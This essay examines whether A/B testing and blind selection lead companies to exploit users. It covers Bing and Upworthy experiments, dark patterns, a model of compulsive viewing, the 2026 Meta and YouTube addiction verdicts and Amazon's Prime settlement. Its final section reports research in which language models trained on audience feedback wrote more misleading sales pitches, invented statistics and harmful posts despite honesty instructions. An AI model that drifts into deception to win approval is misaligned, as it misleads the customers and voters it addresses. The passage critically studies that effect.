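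Suppose Netflix tests 1,000 ideas, of which 100 help and 900 do nothing. If each test has an 80% chance of detecting an idea that helps, Netflix will find about 80 of the 100. About 22 of the other 900 will also look like improvements by chance. That is 2.5% of them, because the 5% threshold is split equally between chance gains and chance losses. So about 22 of the 102 winners are flukes, and a designer who explains why all 102 won will be wrong about those 22, however much psychology she knows.

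Picking the winner in advance is hard too. *Online Experimentation at Microsoft* (Kohavi, Crook and colleagues, 2009) describes a test of six designs for the home-search box on the MSN Real Estate site. Beforehand, 21 people guessed which design would win, and three were right, about as many as expected by chance. The winning design raised the site's referral revenue by almost 10%. All three said they had picked it because it was simpler, which may well be why it won, but the other 18 saw the same designs and chose differently.

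### Selection or foresight?

If experts can seldom tell which ideas will work, most of the improvement must come from discarding the ones that don't. In a talk about Microsoft's tests, Dmitriev (2016) said about a third of the results were positive, a third flat and a third negative. If the good ideas help about as much as the bad ones hurt, a company that released all of them would end up roughly where it started.

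*A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) found almost exactly this at Bing. It analysed 1,466 tests, which lasted 11 days on average and included about 19 million users each. The average idea lowered the success rate of users' search sessions, one of the main metrics, by an estimated 0.0011%, so releasing every idea would have made Bing very slightly worse. Bing's engineers were in much the same position as the snack makers who tried one sweeter recipe and one less sweet.

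But people who can't pick the winner may still know a lot about what to try. A random change to a search engine's code would usually break it, so engineers whose ideas succeed 15% of the time are doing far better than random mutation. Bing is also a mature product, so its engineers presumably made the obvious improvements long ago, perhaps because they understood them well, and have only doubtful ideas left to test.

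The rare big successes are harder to credit to foresight. In 2012, a Microsoft employee suggested changing how Bing displayed ad headlines. The change needed only a few days' work, but managers gave it a low priority, and *Getting the Most Out of A/B and Other Controlled Tests* (Kohavi and Thomke, 2017) reports that it waited for more than six months. When Bing tested it, revenue rose by 12%, worth over $100 million a year in the United States alone. The book chapter *Introduction and Motivation* adds that the change did not significantly hurt the main measures of user experience. The managers who put it off evidently did not foresee its value.

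Successes like this account for most of what Bing has gained from testing. *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of Azevedo and colleagues' paper, *A/B Testing with Fat Tails*, which attributes 74.8% of the historical gains to the best 2% of ideas. A distribution has fat tails when extreme results are much more common than a bell curve would predict. The largest gain in the 1,466 tests was about 24 standard deviations above the average, which would practically never happen under a bell curve. *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2019) mentions similar results from Facebook and eBay.

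When a few surprise successes are worth more than all other ideas combined, a company gains by testing more ideas, even if each test has fewer users. Azevedo and colleagues estimate that Bing could increase its gains by about 18% by running 20% more tests. It could find enough extra ideas just by no longer screening them before testing. The estimate assumes that the ideas managers screen out are as good on average as those they let through, which may be too optimistic. A company that did this would rely less on its managers' judgement and more on blind selection.

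Software may turn out to be better than people at predicting winners. *Squoosh Bench* (2026) gave a forecasting model called UX-1 the variants from 318 completed website tests, each of which had run for more than three weeks. In 84% of the tests, UX-1 correctly predicted whether the original would win, the new variant would win or the result would be inconclusive. Always predicting a win for the new variant would have been right 43% of the time. These were past tests, so UX-1 may do less well on new ones. Even if it does as well, a company could use it to choose variants without learning any more about its customers.

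### Negative words in headlines

Nothing so far shows that testing finds human weaknesses, since Bing's users may have been happy with the new ad headlines. Upworthy is a clearer example. PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests* describes it as a site known for its skill at making content go viral. Its editors wrote several headlines for the same story, showed them to random groups of readers and compared the clicks.

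Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues (2023), in *Negativity drives online news consumption*, analysed 22,743 of these experiments, which covered about 105,000 versions of news stories. Readers saw these versions more than 370 million times and clicked on them 5.7 million times. In a headline of average length, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, while positive words lowered it. Yet Upworthy's headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones. Its editors seem to have been aiming for clicks by whatever means worked, since editors who had set out to exploit an appetite for bad news would presumably have written more negative headlines.

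The finding doesn't depend on one team's way of analysing the data. Two groups studied the Upworthy archive without knowing of each other, submitted almost identical results to the same journal in the same week, and then combined their papers, as LMU's *A new take on an old adage* recounts. But Upworthy randomised which headline each reader saw, not how the headlines were worded, so negative headlines might share something else, such as a more dramatic angle on the story, that accounts for some of the extra clicks.

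The effect is also very small. Only about 1.5% of views led to a click, so one more negative word brought in about one extra click for every 2,800 views. By the formula above, an editor would have needed about 1.9 million views per headline to detect this reliably in a single test, but the average headline got about 3,500.

Selection can still act on a difference too small to detect in a single test. Suppose two headlines get 3,500 views each and differ only by one negative word, and the editor keeps the one that gets more clicks. The negative headline will win about 55% of the time. If the writers then imitate the winners, headlines will get gloomier over thousands of stories, although no editor could have learned why from any one test. Robertson and colleagues could measure the effect only by pooling the results of many tests, which they did long after the editors had made their choices.

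Clicks alone don't show that the readers were worse off. Claire Robertson told PsyPost that she kept going back to negative news during the Covid pandemic, even though she knew it made her feel bad. That kind of gap between choice and benefit leads to overshoot, but the archive doesn't record how Upworthy's readers felt after clicking.

### Dark patterns without a plan

Testing can also lead a company to deceive people without meaning to. Suppose a search engine marks its advertisements with the word "Sponsored", and a designer who finds the label ugly tries a smaller one. More people click on the ads, partly because fewer people notice the label. If the company looks only at clicks, it will keep the smaller label and may later try an even smaller one. Eventually it has a dark pattern, an interface that leads users into choices they would not otherwise make. Everyone who worked on it may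 believe that the ads have become more appealing.

Google redesigned its ad labels in a way that made ads hard to distinguish from ordinary search results, then withdrew the design after a backlash. The redesign alone does not show whether anyone wanted users to be confused. Google was willing to test details too small for anyone to have a theory about. Douglas Bowman, formerly one of its top designers, complained in 2009 that a team unable to choose between two blues was testing 41 shades between them.

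Other dark patterns involve more planning. Some online shops show a clock counting down the last 15 minutes of a special offer that stays valid after the clock reaches zero. Researchers have found such misleading timers on 140 shopping websites. Whoever first wrote one must have known it was false. The trick resembles the fake closing-down sales of ordinary shops, and online marketers could also draw on decades of psychological research into how people make decisions.

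Even then, the designer may need tests to make the trick work. She may know that urgency increases sales but not how long the timer should run to make customers hurry without panicking. She can find that out with an A/B test in a few days. In that case she designed the deception, but it owes a good deal of its effectiveness to selection. Some companies now sell ready-made dark patterns that a website can install with a few lines of code, so a shop can use one with even less understanding of how it works.

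### Potato chips and salad

A company that avoids dark patterns and wants only to please its users could still make them worse off. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare such a company to a party host who sees that a guest has finished the potato chips and refills the bowl. The guest may love chips, or may wish someone would take them away. If the bowl had held salad, the host could safely assume that the guest was happy with it.

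In their model, each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self. If the item on the screen, such as a short video, appeals to the impulsive self, the user goes straight on to the next one. The reflective self gets a chance to leave only when the item doesn't appeal to the impulsive self. The reflective self also decides whether to visit the platform, by weighing the expected enjoyment against other uses of the time.

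The model has four quantities. An item is worth v to the user on average, and W is what the user could have gained by doing something else instead. After each item, q is the probability that the user still wants more. The last quantity, p, is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, which Kleinberg and colleagues call its "moreishness". The expected number of items per visit is

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p),

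and the user's expected net benefit is

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p).

In both formulas, the first term covers the items the user wanted. The second covers the items that came after the user had had enough, which take up time but provide no enjoyment.

Suppose that v = 1.5 and W = 1, and that a video platform tries several ways of choosing what to show.

| Videos | q | p | Videos per visit | Net benefit |
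|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original selection | 9/10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 11/12 | 0 | 12 | 6 |
| Harder to stop watching | 9/10 | 2/3 | 12 | 3 |
| Harder still | 9/10 | 5/6 | 15 | 0 |

An A/B test that measures the length of visits can't distinguish videos that stay interesting for longer from videos that are harder to stop watching. Both raise the average visit from 10 videos to 12, but the first kind makes users better off and the second makes them worse off. If the platform keeps making its videos harder to stop watching, visits lengthen until they reach 15 videos. Beyond that point, the user's reflective self expects a visit to do more harm than good, so the user stays away. The platform's managers would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, and they couldn't tell why from the data on visits.

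A change often makes videos both more enjoyable and harder to stop watching. If v rises with p, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p, benefit follows a curve much like the overshoot curve. It climbs from 5 to 6 as the average visit grows from 10 videos to 11, then falls to 0 at about 18.6 videos. A company that began testing when visits averaged about 10 videos would at first be right to think that longer visits meant happier users, but it couldn't tell from the same figures when that stopped being true.

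Visits can also get longer because users need more time to find what they came for. *Measuring the Business Value of Recommender Systems* (2019) describes a test at Bing, where executives had made the company's share of all search queries a long-term goal. Queries per user rose sharply because people had to search more often to find what they wanted, so a less useful search engine counted as a success by the executives' measure.

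Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the reflective self correctly predicts how much a visit will be worth, so users never visit when they expect to end up worse off. Some real users may underestimate how long they will stay. Others, like the slot machine player Mollie, know what will happen and go anyway. If enough users are like this, visits won't collapse when the benefit reaches zero, and a company could push its product well past that point before seeing any effect in its figures.

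### What people still choose

People decide what to measure, which variants to try and how long to wait for results. Supporters of the design explanation can therefore reply that testing only puts into practice decisions that managers have already made. For example, a company can't learn from a test that a fake countdown timer would increase sales unless someone proposes trying one.

Microsoft's early tests support this reply, because the choice of metric sometimes changed the result. The advertising team for the MSN home page wanted to add three more offers, which it expected to earn tens of thousands of dollars a day. Kohavi and colleagues tested the offers for 12 days and estimated the dollar value of the lost clicks. The click rate fell by only 0.35%, but the lost clicks were worth more than the offers would have earned, so MSN dropped the idea. If the team had counted only advertising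 revenue, it would have added the offers.

A broader metric does not always favour the user. On MSN's video site, the team compared showing an ad before the first video with showing it afterwards, and tracked whether users came back over six weeks. Showing the ad afterwards raised the return rate by just over 2% but cut the number of ads shown by more than half, so the extra loyalty did not make up for the lost advertising. The team also found that users were not sensitive to the time between ads, so it allowed ads to appear more often by cutting the minimum interval from 180 seconds to 90.

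Short tests can also miss effects that take a long time to appear. In 2015, Henning Hohnhold and colleagues at Google reported that people who see poor ads gradually learn to ignore ads in general, an effect they called "ads blindness". To measure it, they showed two groups of users different ads for a long period and then showed both groups the same ones. Any difference in how often the groups then clicked had to come from what they had learned earlier. A short test would have made extra ads look more profitable than they were, because users would not yet have learned to ignore them. Google used the findings to cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by half.

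Google's managers could make that decision only because they had chosen to measure for longer. This helped users because those who disliked the ads stopped clicking on them, but it won't help the users of every product. A casino that followed its customers for a year might find that its most harmful machines had the most loyal players, and order more of those machines.

Long-run effects are also hard to measure precisely. In the Bing tests that Azevedo and colleagues analysed, the typical margin of error for one long-run metric was more than five times as large as for the success rate of searches. Bing would need about 30 times as many users to measure it with the same precision. A company may therefore settle for clicks, which it can measure in a week, without anyone deciding to ignore the harm.

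A company that relies on return visits as a safeguard will also learn of the problem very late, because in Kleinberg and colleagues' model, people keep coming back until the platform does them no good at all. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest surveying users about how satisfied they were with a visit, or how much of their time on the platform they had not wanted to spend there. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, but a company only needs enough answers to see whether the changes that lengthen visits also make people less satisfied. If they do, managers will know that many users wish they had not stayed so long, even though they may still not know why those users stayed.

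## What have companies done after learning that a successful feature does harm?

Managers often adopt a feature for ordinary reasons, keep it because it performs well, and learn only later that it harms some users. In 2006, the designer Aza Raskin created infinite scroll, which loads more of a page as the reader nears the bottom, to save people from clicking "next". Other sites copied it, and visitors who never reached the end of a page had one less reason to leave. Raskin later said he regretted creating it. Infinite scroll could spread without anyone wanting users to spend whole evenings scrolling. But a company that learns its users are losing evenings this way, and keeps the feature for the extra traffic, is knowingly selecting a harmful design, much as cigarette makers kept selling a product they knew caused cancer.

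In such cases, the origin of a feature reveals little about the company's aims. Records from after the company learned of the harm are more useful, especially those that show which alternatives managers rejected and why. Lawsuits against social media companies have made many such records public, and in 2026 executives testified at trial.

### K.G.M. against Meta and YouTube

The first social media addiction case to reach an American jury began in Los Angeles early that year. The plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman whom the court called K.G.M., had sued Meta (which owns Instagram and Facebook), Google (which owns YouTube), Snap and TikTok. Snap and TikTok settled before the trial. Fox Business' *Jury finds Meta, Google liable in landmark social media addiction trial* reports that she started using YouTube at 6 and Instagram at 9, and that her lawyers said features such as the endless feed were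 meant to "hook" young users. She testified that social media had made her depressed. Asked why she had stayed, she said "it's too hard to be without it", according to ABA Journal's *Plaintiff testifies about addiction in trial against social media companies*.

Under a 1996 law known as Section 230, technology companies are not responsible for what their users post. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) explains that her lawyers got around this by focusing on how the companies built their platforms. That focus makes the trial unusually relevant to how features come to be harmful. But the law also gave the lawyers an incentive to blame the feed for distress that may have come partly from the pictures in it.

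Executives from both companies, including Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied that they had designed their products to be addictive. According to California Insider, they also testified that they did not believe clinical social media addiction exists. A YouTube vice-president said his own children spent five or six hours a day on such platforms. If he was sincere, he presumably did not think the platforms were dangerous. Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial* reports that jurors later said they had not found Zuckerberg credible. But an unconvincing denial is weak evidence that an executive knew of a danger, so internal documents matter more.

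Documents that became public in November 2025, in related federal lawsuits, include an exchange in which an Instagram researcher wrote that "IG is a drug" and a colleague replied that they were "basically pushers". The exchange shows that some employees had noticed a resemblance between their work and selling drugs. They may have been joking, and it doesn't show that anyone set out to create addicts.

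Project Mercury, a study that Meta began in 2019, is more direct evidence of what the company knew. People who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. Meta ended the project and has said that the method was flawed, though at least one employee maintained that the study had found a causal effect. Meta's objection is reasonable, because people who know they have given up Facebook may expect to feel better and report that they do. But if Meta doubted the result, it could have run a better study. Google did roughly this in its long study of ads blindness, though in that case the answer could protect its revenue.

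### The questions for the jury

In its verdict of March 25, 2026, the jury answered yes to all seven questions about each company in the Los Angeles County Superior Court's *Verdict Form — Meta* (2026) and the matching *Verdict Form — YouTube* (2026). It also answered yes to one more question about each company in the *Verdict Form — Compensatory Damages and Claim of Punitive Conduct*.

| Question about each company | What a "yes" establishes |
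|---|---|
| Was it negligent in the design or operation of its platform? | Lack of reasonable care |
| Was this negligence a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Harm to one person |
| Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that the platform was or was likely to be dangerous to minors? | Knowledge, or a failure to find out |
| Did it know, or should it reasonably have known, that users would not realise this? | Knowledge, or a failure to find out |
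| Did it fail to warn adequately? | Inadequate warning |
| Would a reasonable company have warned users or told them how to use the platform safely? | A departure from normal care |
| Was the failure to warn or instruct a substantial factor in harming K.G.M.? | Harm to one person |
| Did it act with malice, oppression or fraud? | Conscious wrongdoing, but not necessarily an aim to injure |

Jurors could answer yes to the first seven questions without deciding that a company wanted to exploit anyone, or even that it knew of the danger, as long as they thought it should have known. A company that had never looked into the matter could have received the same answers to these questions. Colorado Public Radio's *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (2026) therefore goes too far in saying that the jury determined the companies "knew" their platforms were dangerous.

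The last question is different because malice, oppression and fraud all require some awareness. Section 3294 of the California Civil Code defines malice as intending to injure someone or engaging in "despicable conduct" with "a willful and conscious disregard" of others' rights or safety. Oppression also requires conscious disregard, and fraud requires misstating or concealing a known fact. Jurors needed clear and convincing evidence of at least one of the three, a higher standard of proof than for the other questions.

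The jury therefore thought each company had consciously done something wrong, but its answer does not show which of the three applied or, if it was malice, which kind. A company that kept a feature because it was profitable, while consciously disregarding the risk to children, could meet the definition of malice without wanting to injure any of them. According to a court decision quoted in Justia's *California Civil Jury Instructions (CACI)* (2017), the conduct must also be despicable, which the court explained with words such as "vile" and "contemptible".

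K.G.M.'s lawyers described the result more strongly. The Lanier Law Firm's *Jury Orders $3 Million in Punitive Damages Against Meta and YouTube* says that the damages were for "deliberately designing addictive social media platforms" and that the companies had acted with "malice, oppression, and fraud". The jury never answered a question about whether the companies deliberately designed their platforms to be addictive, and the verdict form used "or" instead of "and", so the jury did not have to find all three.

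The jury awarded K.G.M. $3 million for the harm and another $3 million to punish the companies. It held Meta 70% responsible and YouTube 30%, and split the punitive damages the same way, so Meta's total was $4.2 million and YouTube's $1.8 million. California requires nine of twelve jurors to agree on a civil verdict, and according to Good Morning America, ten sided with K.G.M. on every question about negligence and failure to warn, while two sided with the companies.

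### The companies challenge the verdict

Both companies asked the judge, Carolyn Kuhl, to overturn the verdict or order a new trial. YouTube's lawyers argued that the evidence did not support an inference that the company "actually believed its service was harming youth", according to *Meta, YouTube Seek New Trial in Bellwether in Addiction Liability Case* (2026). This was the right point to contest, since a company cannot consciously disregard a danger it does not believe exists. The lawyers also said that an attack on likes, notifications and personalised feeds was an attack on free speech.

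Insurance Journal's *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case* (2026) reports that Kuhl refused both requests on June 9 and rejected the companies' argument that Section 230 protected them. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which represents K.G.M., quotes her as finding "substantial evidence" that Meta had run Instagram with "a willful and conscious disregard". This kind of malice doesn't require an intent to injure. Kuhl was deciding only whether the evidence was strong enough to support the jury's verdict, so her ruling doesn't mean she would have reached the same conclusion.

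Meta filed notice of an appeal in July. Its lawyers were to set out their arguments later, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The verdict does not bind other courts, according to Scientific American's *What the Meta and Google verdict means for your social media feed*, but lawyers in similar cases will use it to judge what a settlement is worth.

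No second Los Angeles jury has reached a verdict on the same kind of claim. Two more teenagers, S.J. and K.D.B., were due to go to trial together that autumn, and both had already settled with TikTok and YouTube. Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026) reports that Meta settled with S.J. a few days before jury selection and with K.D.B. on October 30, two days after it began. Reuters' *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026) reports that Snap settled on November 2. Companies may settle to avoid embarrassing evidence or because a trial would cost more, so these settlements don't prove anything about what the companies knew.

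### New Mexico and the other states

The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury found that Meta had misled consumers about the safety of its products and endangered children, and imposed $375 million in civil penalties. The state had accused Meta of making Instagram a "breeding ground" for child predators, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Instagram, YouTube found liable in lawsuit*. Law360's *Meta Owes Another $567M To Address Harm To NM Kids* reports that a judge ordered Meta in August to pay a further $567 million to address the harm. In October, a New Mexico judge imposed a $25 billion penalty in a separate case about privacy and hate speech.

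Like the tobacco lawsuit, the New Mexico case was largely about deception. A company can deceive people about a harm it did not plan, but if it hides what it has learned, it knows about the harm.

Four of the states that sued Meta in 2023 went to trial against it in federal court in Oakland on August 18, and their lawyers did allege intent. The Associated Press' *Trial for Meta begins with states arguing its platforms preyed on vulnerability* (2026) reports that Megan O'Neill, a California deputy attorney general, told jurors that Meta had researched children's sensitivity to rewards and social feedback. She said staff then discussed how to change Instagram in response. She promised to show the jury a Meta study called "The young ones are the best ones".

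The title alone is weak evidence of exploitation, since a toothpaste company might also prefer young customers, who can keep buying for more years. The discussions O'Neill described would be better evidence if they showed staff choosing a feature because children would find it hard to resist. Researchers can also study children's impulse control to protect them.

The states' first witness, Arturo Béjar, described something closer to selection with knowledge. Béjar, a former engineering director at Facebook who later returned as a safety contractor, said that engineers had "very good ideas" for showing young users less content about eating disorders, but that each idea "got whittled down to a little pebble" in review. Meta's lawyer, Paul Schmidt, replied that the states' main complaint was that they would have made the improvements a little differently. Both accounts could be true, since a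 company can make many real improvements while rejecting the ones that would cost it the most.

The jury never decided between them, because Meta settled with nearly every state on August 26. Under the terms, which still needed a court's approval, Meta would pay up to $17 billion over ten years, limit users under 18 to two hours a day, block their overnight use and stop showing them how many likes a post has, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Only a parent could lift the time limits. The full payment would average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1% of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion, according to PBS News' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). Florida refused to join, and its attorney general called the payouts "peanuts", The Philadelphia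 Inquirer (2026) reports.

Some of the terms become stricter if other platforms accept similar restrictions. The daily limit would fall from two hours to one, and the overnight block would grow from six hours to nine. The condition makes sense if teenagers who reach their limit on Instagram open another app. Meta would then lose their time and the teenagers would gain nothing, much as in Yudkowsky's race between game makers. A company in that position may keep a harmful feature because it expects its competitors to keep theirs.

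### Features that Meta chose to keep

The settlement also bans filters that imitate cosmetic surgery for users under 18. Meta had suspended such filters in 2019 because of concerns about body image, and several executives wanted to make the ban permanent. In court papers from 2023, state attorneys general alleged that Zuckerberg overruled the executives in 2020. He reportedly cited demand for the filters and said he had seen no data showing they did harm.

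If the allegation is accurate, Zuckerberg knew that colleagues were worried but did not accept that they were right. He also required stronger evidence of harm than of demand, since he accepted people's use of the filters as enough to show demand but did not accept the experts' concern as enough to show harm. A company that always decides this way will keep many harmful features without ever having proof that they are harmful, because it can count uses immediately, while an eating disorder may take years to develop.

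Like counts support the critics' case less clearly. Instagram tested hiding them, hoping people would compare themselves with others less. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2021 that Meta's researchers had seen no change in overall well-being. The company let users choose whether to hide the counts instead of hiding them for everyone. It may have made that choice because the change didn't work, rather than to protect its profits. To tell which, investigators need the results for users' well-being as well as those for engagement, and the reasons managers gave at the time.

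### The dispute over addiction

Throughout the Los Angeles trial, the companies argued that scientists have not shown that social media causes mental health problems. After the verdict, a Meta spokesperson said that teenagers' mental health was "profoundly complex" and could not be linked to a single app. Google said that YouTube was a streaming platform, not social media. These arguments dispute the harm itself, and if there was none, the companies could not have learned of it and disregarded it.

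Some independent experts share part of this view. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026), by the technology writer Mike Masnick, quotes Jacqueline Nesi, a clinical psychologist at Brown University. Nesi says researchers disagree about whether to call non-drug compulsive behaviours other than gambling "addiction". Supporters of the term say people lose control and continue despite harm. Critics say that the studies rely on self-reports, that others have not replicated the findings, and that many heavy users show no serious impairment unless they already had other problems.

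Nesi thinks a small number of people use social media so compulsively that "addiction" may be the right word, but that it is the wrong word for the vast majority. Masnick concludes that the verdicts rest on a mistaken premise. That seems too strong for the Los Angeles case, where jurors had to decide whether the platforms had harmed K.G.M., who could be one of that small number. His objection works better against claims that the platforms have caused a mental health crisis among young people in general. Nesi also thinks that reserving the word for those few strengthens the case for holding platforms accountable.

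Harm to a small minority is also hard to see in averages. Suppose a feature lowers the well-being of 2% of users by one standard deviation, a large drop, and doesn't affect the rest. The average falls by only 0.02 standard deviations. By the usual formula for A/B tests, a researcher would need about 40,000 people in each group (16/0.02²) to have an 80% chance of detecting this. Many academic studies are much smaller, so their failure to find an effect would be weak evidence that nobody is harmed.

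A large platform could easily survey that many people, but one that never does can use the same arithmetic to claim it didn't know about the harm. That claim is weaker if the company surveyed its users, disliked the answer and stopped surveying them.

### Amazon Prime

The harm is much easier to identify when customers pay for something they did not mean to buy. In June 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission sued Amazon over Prime, its paid membership programme. The agency said Amazon had enrolled people without their consent through dark patterns at the checkout, where the option to buy without joining was harder to find. Customers could join with a click or two, but had to get through four pages, six clicks and fifteen options to cancel. Amazon's staff called the cancellation process "Iliad", which the agency took as a reference to Homer's epic about a long and arduous war.

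Business Insider reported in 2022, using internal documents, that Amazon knew customers were signing up for Prime by accident, and that it had tried clearer designs but shelved them when sign-ups fell. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon's leaders also slowed or rejected changes to make cancelling easier because those changes hurt the company's finances. The commission quoted employees who called the business of driving subscriptions "a bit of a shady world" and described unwanted subscriptions as "an unspoken cancer".

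A fall in sign-ups does not by itself prove that the old page deceived people. Suppose 1,000 shoppers join through a confusing page and 850 through a clear one. Some of the missing 150 never wanted Prime, but others may have wanted it and been put off by the extra reading. A company could distinguish these groups by checking whether members who joined through the confusing page ever used what they were paying for.

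The settlement used a test of this kind. In September 2025, a few days after the trial began, Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion in refunds. Customers qualified for an automatic refund if they had joined through one of the disputed pages and had used Prime's benefits no more than three times in a year. Amazon also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime and an easy way to cancel. It admitted no wrongdoing and said it had always followed the law, but shortly before the trial a judge had ruled that it broke the law by taking customers' billing details before telling them all the terms.

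### When the gain depends on the harm

The records from Amazon are closer to proof of exploitative intent than most of those from Meta, because Amazon's gain came directly from the harm. One way to tell an aim from a side effect is to imagine removing the harm while keeping the gain. Meta would surely have accepted an equally popular cosmetic filter that damaged nobody's body image, since it earned nothing from the damage. Keeping the existing filter shows at most that the company was unwilling to give up its popularity. Amazon could not have removed the harm to accidental subscribers and kept their money, because the harm was that they were paying. If managers understood this when they shelved the clearer pages, they were choosing to profit from customers' mistakes, whatever the reason for the original design.

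Compulsive scrolling falls between the two. In Kleinberg and colleagues' example of videos that became harder to stop watching, an average visit included 12 videos, 2 of them watched after the user had had enough. A platform that eliminated those two would lose a sixth of its viewing and the advertising that went with it. The platform's profit from those two videos depends on the user's weakness, just as Amazon's depended on customers' confusion. But its managers see only that the user watched 12 videos, and may honestly believe that the user wanted them all. To prove that they aimed to exploit users, someone would have to show that they knew which viewing was unwanted and kept the feature because of it.

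The public evidence from the 2026 trials does not go that far, but it supports the conclusion that people at Meta knew of serious risks to some young users and that the company rejected or weakened changes that might have reduced them. There is less evidence about what YouTube's managers believed, though the jury gave the same answers about both companies. O'Neill's account of staff adapting Instagram to children's weaknesses would be evidence of an aim if the documents supported it, but the case settled before the jury could judge the documents.

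## Do AI systems exploit people when they are only told to compete?

The lawyers in the Meta trials could question employees about who had proposed a feature and why. Those questions are harder to answer when a language model, such as the one behind ChatGPT, writes the advertisement or designs the page. A manager may have asked only for more sales, and the model may have produced a misleading page that nobody at the company intended.

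If such a page exploits people, the model may have learned to do this from feedback, because a company trained it on whatever customers clicked or bought. This can be as blind as an A/B test. The model may instead have copied a trick that people may once have designed on purpose, since its training data include a lot of advertising and marketing advice. Or it may have reasoned from the situation that a false claim would win customers. This is closest to what a human designer does, except that nobody at the company needs to have had the idea.

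### Moloch's Bargain

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what language models learn from an audience's feedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, with about eight billion parameters each. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics listed on Amazon, campaign speeches for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. El and Zou use the term "Moloch's Bargain" for competitive success that makes models less aligned, which here means less honest or more harmful.

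For each product, candidate or article, a model wrote two versions of a text, and twenty simulated people chose between them. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, played all twenty from short character sketches of people such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz*. El and Zou then trained the first model in one of two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, they discarded the version that lost the vote and trained the model to write more like the winner. This is close to pure blind selection, because the training signal includes which version won but not why. In text feedback, they also trained the model to predict what each simulated person thought of the two versions, which gave it something like the customers' reasons.

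El and Zou instructed the models to be honest throughout. In the sales prompt, for example, they told the model to encourage customers to buy "while staying true to the provided description". After training, they used GPT-4o, a more capable model, to look for harmful content in what the models wrote about 1,024 new products, candidates and articles. They checked 100 of its judgements by hand and mostly agreed, though GPT-4o had missed several posts that they thought encouraged dangerous behaviour.

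| Share of texts with the problem | Before training | After rejection fine-tuning | After text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading sales pitches, Qwen | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% |
| Misleading sales pitches, Llama | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist language in speeches, Qwen | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% |
| Populist language in speeches, Llama | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
| Invented figures in speeches, Qwen | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% |
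| Invented figures in speeches, Llama | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Posts that encourage harm, Qwen | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% |
| Posts that encourage harm, Llama | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Invented figures in posts, Qwen | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% |
| Invented figures in posts, Llama | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

Most of the rates rose, but many started very low. Qwen's misleading pitches became 57% more common after rejection fine-tuning, rising from about 9 in 1,024 to about 15, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. The number of Qwen's posts with invented figures rose from about 17 to 49 after text feedback, which is much too large a rise to be due to chance. But the number for Llama fell from about 80 to about 57.

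After rejection fine-tuning, Llama's pitches were chosen over the untrained model's 56.3% of the time, while Qwen's were chosen only 50.1% of the time. If Qwen's pitches did become more misleading, the deception brought almost no extra sales.

For sales and elections, the abstract combines results from different training runs, which makes the tradeoff look neater than it was. It puts a 6.3% increase in sales next to a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. Both figures are for Llama, but the sales gain comes from rejection fine-tuning and the rise in deception from text feedback. Under rejection fine-tuning, deception rose by 5.7%. For elections, the abstract combines a 4.9% gain in vote share for Llama with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populism from Qwen. Only the social media figures, a 7.5% gain in engagement with 188.6% more disinformation, come from a single training run. The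 gains are also percentage points above an even split of the audience's choices, so a 6.3% increase in sales does not mean that a shop would sell 6.3% more.

El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated people defined only by their age, sex, education, income and whether they lived in a city. As before, misleading pitches and populist language became more common. On average, however, invented figures in speeches did not become more common, and posts that encouraged harm became slightly rarer. Some of the damage therefore depends on the audience.

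Real people also preferred Llama's pitches after it was trained with text feedback. In an online survey about 49 products, 38 participants chose the trained version over the version from before training in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. A model can evidently learn from a simulated audience how to appeal to a real one. Most of the preference must have come from something other than deception, such as livelier writing, because at the rate in the table only about one of the 49 trained pitches would have been misleading.

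The simulated shoppers also could not check whether a claim was true. One trained model described a watch case as made of silicone, although the product description did not mention the material. A simulated shopper could only judge whether the claim was appealing, whereas a real customer who received a plastic case might return it and leave a bad review. El and Zou acknowledge that feedback from real people might penalize fabrication and reduce the harm.

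### Feedback from real users

*Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a Meta model that suggests alternative wordings to businesses that advertise on Facebook. Many of these businesses had already tested several texts with the same picture, so Meta had records of which texts people clicked more often. The researchers used these records to train a separate model to score advertisements. They then used reinforcement learning, which makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earns a reward, to train AdLlama to write texts that scored highly. They added a penalty for length because the texts otherwise grew too long.

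An ordinary A/B test selects one advertisement, whereas training of this kind changes the model that writes the advertisements. Whatever worked in many past comparisons can then influence every new advertisement, without anyone having to identify what it was.

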